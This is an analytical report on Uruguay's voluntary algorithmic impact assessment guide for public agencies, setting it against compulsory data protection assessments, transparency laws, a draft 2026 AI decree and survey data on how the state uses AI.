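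The duties seem more valuable than the points. AGESIC could have attached a few duties to single answers without calculating a score. It could have advised that a person make the final decision whenever the effects are "difficult to reverse" or worse, or that an outside expert review any system with a "very high" impact. These rules would have been easy to understand and hard to offset with good marks elsewhere, though teams could still have shaded their answers to avoid them.

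## Whether agencies must use the guide, and whether they do

Uruguayan agencies don't have to complete an EIA. In its 2024 recommendations on algorithmic transparency, AGESIC writes that agencies "must" carry out a data protection impact assessment when an AI project involves personal data, citing Decree 64/020. It also recommends an algorithmic impact assessment and suggests its own 2020 guide as a tool.

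AGESIC's use of "must" is weak evidence that the law requires something. Elsewhere in the same document, AGESIC writes that agencies must manage a system's risks rigorously, with special attention to human rights, and cites no law for it. The decree makes the data protection assessment compulsory, regardless of AGESIC's wording. No comparable rule has been found for the EIA, so it appears to be only a recommendation.

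### When a data protection assessment is compulsory

The decree, which dates from February 2020, is narrower than AGESIC's summary of it. Baladán, in *Las evaluaciones de impacto en Uruguay*, a presentation by a legal adviser to the data protection regulator, lists the cases in which an organisation needs an assessment:

- it uses sensitive data as its main business
- it plans permanent or stable processing of specially protected data, or of data about criminal, civil or administrative offences
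- it evaluates personal characteristics in order to create or use profiles
- it processes data about especially vulnerable groups, in particular children or people with disabilities
- it processes data about 35,000 people or more
- it sends data to countries or international organisations without adequate protection

The regulator, URCDP, can add further cases. Its *Resolución N° 30 2020* (2020) added all processing of biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints.

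Handling personal data is therefore not enough on its own to require an assessment. Software that books appointments for 5,000 people handles their names and telephone numbers but would probably fall outside the list, although AGESIC's sentence, read literally, includes it. In its advice on databases, the Gobierno de Uruguay gives the narrower rule that an organisation needs an assessment if one of the cases in article 6 of the decree applies.

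For systems that judge individuals, the difference may not matter much, because scoring people usually involves profiling them. The disability benefits team imagined earlier would meet at least three of the conditions, since its model processes health data, builds profiles and deals with people with disabilities. The gap is larger for systems that affect people without using data about them. A model that decides which districts get more food safety inspections could leave a poor district with too few for years without profiling anyone. The EIA, which is optional, may be the only official questionnaire that fits such a project.

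The compulsory assessment also has consequences that the EIA lacks. According to Baladán, the assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, check compliance with data protection rules, evaluate the risks to people's rights and detail the security measures. An organisation that finds a significant potential risk must tell URCDP how it has addressed or will address the risk, and by when. URCDP can open inspections on its own initiative and impose sanctions.

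URCDP's *Guía de Evaluación de Impacto en la Protección de Datos*, prepared with its Argentine counterpart, also uses a stricter method. Teams score each risk by its likelihood and impact, once without counting existing controls and once with them. On the sample scale, a risk that still scores above 7 needs a treatment plan, and one between 3 and 6 needs evidence that the controls work. Organisations may design their own scales, but under the guide, they are to abandon the project if they cannot reduce a serious risk. URCDP published these scores and thresholds in the same year that AGESIC left them out of the EIA.

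URCDP also reads "data protection" broadly, and wants teams to consider harm to other rights, including equality and physical and mental integrity, when that harm comes through the use of personal data. A benefits team that did this might notice that its model ranks psychiatric conditions too low. The compulsory assessment can therefore do part of what the EIA does, although a team that treats it as a security exercise would miss this problem.

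### What people can ask for

People have some rights whether or not a team has studied its system. Under article 1 of Law 18.331 (IMPO's official text, *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2008), data protection is a right inherent to the human person. AGESIC highlights three other articles of the law as relevant to AI. Article 13 covers information on how an organisation uses personal data, article 14 gives people access to their own data, and article 16 gives them a right not to be subject to an automated system that significantly affects them.

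Article 13 requires organisations to disclose the criteria, process and software they use for automated profiling. An applicant for disability benefit could use this to ask why their application was near the bottom of the queue, and the agency would have five working days to answer.

Article 16 is harder to apply to that case. The agency could argue that an official makes every decision, while the applicant could reply that waiting eight months because of a ranking is a significant effect in itself. AGESIC doesn't explain how much human involvement puts a system outside the article's scope.

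Anyone can request information under Law 18.381, on access to public information, not only the people whose data a system uses. AGESIC interprets the law to mean that all information on how public bodies use and control algorithms is public in principle. A body asked how a system generally works must explain it or say why it can't. It can withhold material only case by case. To classify information as reserved, for example, it must cite a legal ground, show the harm that disclosure would cause and set a time limit. It must still release a public version of whatever it can disclose.

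Contracts with suppliers are the weak point, because AGESIC accepts that a confidentiality clause between an agency and a developer may prevent disclosure. An agency could therefore give up much of the public's access when it buys the software, probably before the public knows the system exists.

A completed EIA held by an agency would presumably count as public information under this reading. But neither law requires agencies to create one, so an agency might respond to a request by saying that it has none.

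### What the newer laws added

According to Presidencia de Uruguay (2025), Article 74 of Law 20.212, which gave AGESIC its AI mandate in 2023, names ethical development, human rights and innovation as criteria for "an eventual future regulation" of AI. Naming these criteria does not oblige agencies to assess anything. Convergencialatina's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) reports that AGESIC coordinated the strategy for 2024 to 2030, which followed a year after the law, and that a strategic committee of public bodies approved it. That account does not suggest that the strategy made the EIA compulsory.

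The same law is much firmer on cybersecurity. It lets AGESIC act against bodies that do not meet their obligations, as Presidencia de Uruguay notes in the preamble to another decree. Maneiro's overview of AGESIC's legal framework also lists a national incident register and requirements for state tenders. Any of these tools could have an equivalent for algorithmic assessments. For instance, a tender could require the supplier to give the agency what it needs to complete an EIA.

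The government came closer to such a duty on 2 December 2025, with a decree on controlled test environments. AGESIC was responsible for proposing the decree, which lets innovative projects run for up to two years under official supervision, sometimes with exemptions from ordinary rules. Article 12 requires applicants to submit a data protection impact assessment where Decree 64/020 applies, an estimate of the harm the project could cause, ways to compensate people and the guarantees adopted. It does not mention an algorithmic impact study.

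The estimate of harm partly overlaps with the EIA, and compensation goes beyond anything in the EIA. The supervising body may also ask for other documents, so it could require an EIA without a new law. But the decree covers only projects that enter a test environment, not the ordinary systems that agencies buy or build.

### The decree announced in November 2026

A broader decree was in preparation in late 2026. On 24 November, Magni's (2026) El País article *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* reported that President Yamandú Orsi would sign a decree on AI in the public administration. A day later, la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) reported that AGESIC was still working on a proposal it planned to send to the executive. The two accounts can both be correct if Orsi had announced that he would sign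 a text AGESIC had not yet finished.

Orsi seems not to have signed it by early December. As of 4 December, the broadcaster Telenoche's list of decree news had no report of a signing, although it included a pensions decree that Orsi signed around 25 November.

According to Telenoche, the draft provides for risk evaluation, human supervision of systems, and channels for queries and complaints, which Magni says AGESIC would run. The Caras y Caretas headline *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial* refers to a duty to disclose when the state uses AI. The EIA has no question about such disclosure.

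No public text of the draft decree has turned up, and the published summaries don't mention the EIA. "Risk evaluation" might mean the existing 2020 questionnaire, a new one or something much looser. If the government made the 2020 questionnaire compulsory, the decree would also need to specify who reads the completed questionnaires and what happens when one describes a dangerous system.

### The AI Observatory's first survey

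Determining whether agencies use the guide would first require knowing which of them have AI. AGESIC and the access to information regulator created the AI Observatory to identify those agencies, under an open government plan for 2021 to 2024. OECD's *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025) classifies the initiative as non-binding.

Between December 2023 and May 2024 the two bodies sent a form to 60 public organisations. Their list included ministries, state companies, departmental governments, the judiciary and the legislature. The results are in AGESIC's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*. Only 22 organisations replied. Nine of them said they had no AI, and the other 13 reported 27 uses:

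| Type of body | Operating | In development, testing or discontinued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central administration | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Decentralised services | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomous entities | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-state public bodies | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Departmental governments | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 27 |

These figures are probably too low. The form asked only for projects that had a defined problem and a place in the organisation's strategic plan, which leaves out informal experiments. The missing replies matter more, because the ministries of the interior and of social development and the social security bank are not among the 22, and decisions about policing and benefits can seriously affect people.

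People take part in the final decision in 18 of the 27 reported uses, usually with the system's output as one input. No person takes part in the other nine. Some of those may be low-stakes, because eight of the 27 uses involve chatbots or similar help, where a "final decision" may just be an answer about opening hours. AGESIC's summary doesn't identify the nine or show whether any of them were operating.

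If the planned decree covered only the ministries and the Presidency, like the 2009 decree on information security, it would miss most of the uses reported in the table, since 20 of the 27 were outside the central administration. Ceibal, the educational technology centre, reported eight, and the state insurance bank reported four.

### Signs that anyone has used the EIA

The Observatory can't establish how widely agencies use the guide, because its form has no field for an EIA, or even for the compulsory data protection assessment. An agency could mention either under "other considerations", which is optional. AGESIC's list of what agencies should report includes the technology, the type of training data, the level of automation and the main difficulties. AGESIC also recommends that agencies publish some basic facts about each system on their own websites, but these don't include a completed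 assessment.

A brief web search found no completed EIA. The OECD and Hernández comment favourably on the guide's questions, but their comments aren't evidence that any agency has answered them. AGESIC calls the study a "valuable tool" in the 2020 guide, but it wrote that when it published the form, before anyone could have used it much.

This search found no public evidence that agencies have used the guide, but occasional private use seems plausible. Because the form stays with the team, a team could have completed it in 2022 and left it in a shared folder. If agencies had used the guide routinely for six years, though, someone would probably have mentioned it in a tender, a talk or a published file. Routine use therefore seems implausible, though a longer search could change that.

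AGESIC would be a good place to look for evidence that the guide is used, because it reported three AI uses in the survey, two of them already operating. If it had applied its guide to those systems, it could publish the answers as an example for other agencies. For the rest, an information request to each of the 60 organisations would give a far better answer than a web search.

The guide could apply to a growing number of systems. *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos* (Barrios, 2026) describes a laboratory run by Uruguay and Microsoft that had completed three projects by October 2026 and had five under way, in areas such as pest detection, document processing and official paperwork. *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado* (Cardozo) reports a plan for 16 projects a year, at a total annual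 cost of $400,000. Two years at that rate would produce more projects than the 2024 survey found. One of the first projects is for processing applications at AGESIC itself.

### Advice first, or rules first?

AGESIC describes its 2024 recommendations as an initial step and algorithmic transparency as a continuous process. There is a reasonable case for going slowly. Agencies told the Observatory that they lacked staff, suitable tools and good data, and most of those it contacted did not answer. An agency that can't spare anyone for a survey is unlikely to do a careful impact study just because a decree requires one, and may treat it as a formality. Few of the reported systems were operating in 2024, so there was still time to train people before requiring impact studies. Presidencia de Uruguay has since authorised an agreement with UNESCO to train officials from all 19 departments in responsible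 AI use.

Support from AGESIC also seems to help agencies complete their commitments. Open Government Partnership's *Informe de resultados del IRM* (2025), an independent review of the plan that created the Observatory, found that 18 of the plan's 29 commitments were complete or substantially complete, but only two had produced significant results. Many of the officials responsible considered AGESIC's help essential. The review covers open government generally, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that agencies can be persuaded to publish a document without much changing afterwards.

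People who want rules to come first worry about what happens in the meantime. *Inteligencia artificial*, da Rocha's (2026) column in la diaria, states this position in its subtitle, "regulate before depending". The point is strong when applied to public agencies, because an unfavourable assessment is much harder to act on once officials rely on a system and the old procedure has gone. If the study is voluntary, the team with the most to lose from a bad result also decides whether to do it.

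Voluntary self-assessment can also leave out other people with a stake in the system. The labour institute Cuesta Duarte makes a related complaint in its introduction to an article by Raso Delgue (2026), in *Los desafíos de las relaciones laborales ante la inteligencia artificial*. It says the debate on regulation lacks the voice of workers and their organisations. A team completing the EIA must say whether its project will greatly affect staff, but it can answer without asking them.

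Orsi has tried to appeal to both camps. At an event in New York in September 2026, the president called for regulation that protects rights and proposed promoting Uruguay as a trusted regional hub for developing and testing AI, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). The two aims can coexist, since clear rules may attract cautious companies, but a government competing for projects will also feel pressure to require less of them.

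The gradual approach makes most sense if the government learns from the voluntary stage. AGESIC could have collected completed forms, found out which questions teams misunderstood and revised the guide before anyone made it compulsory. There is no sign that it did, and after six years there is no published count of users. Adding one question to the Observatory's form, on whether the team did an EIA and where to read it, would be an easy way to start.

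AGESIC develops AI systems as well as advising on them, so if the study became compulsory, it would be a poor choice as the only reviewer of its own projects. URCDP might be a better reviewer, but it is currently part of AGESIC. Pereira, in *Blancos y colorados proponen combinar Unidad de Acceso a la Información Pública*, reports on a bill to combine URCDP with the access to information regulator and place both directly under the Presidency. They would then be separate from AGESIC but would still answer to the Presidency, as AGESIC does.
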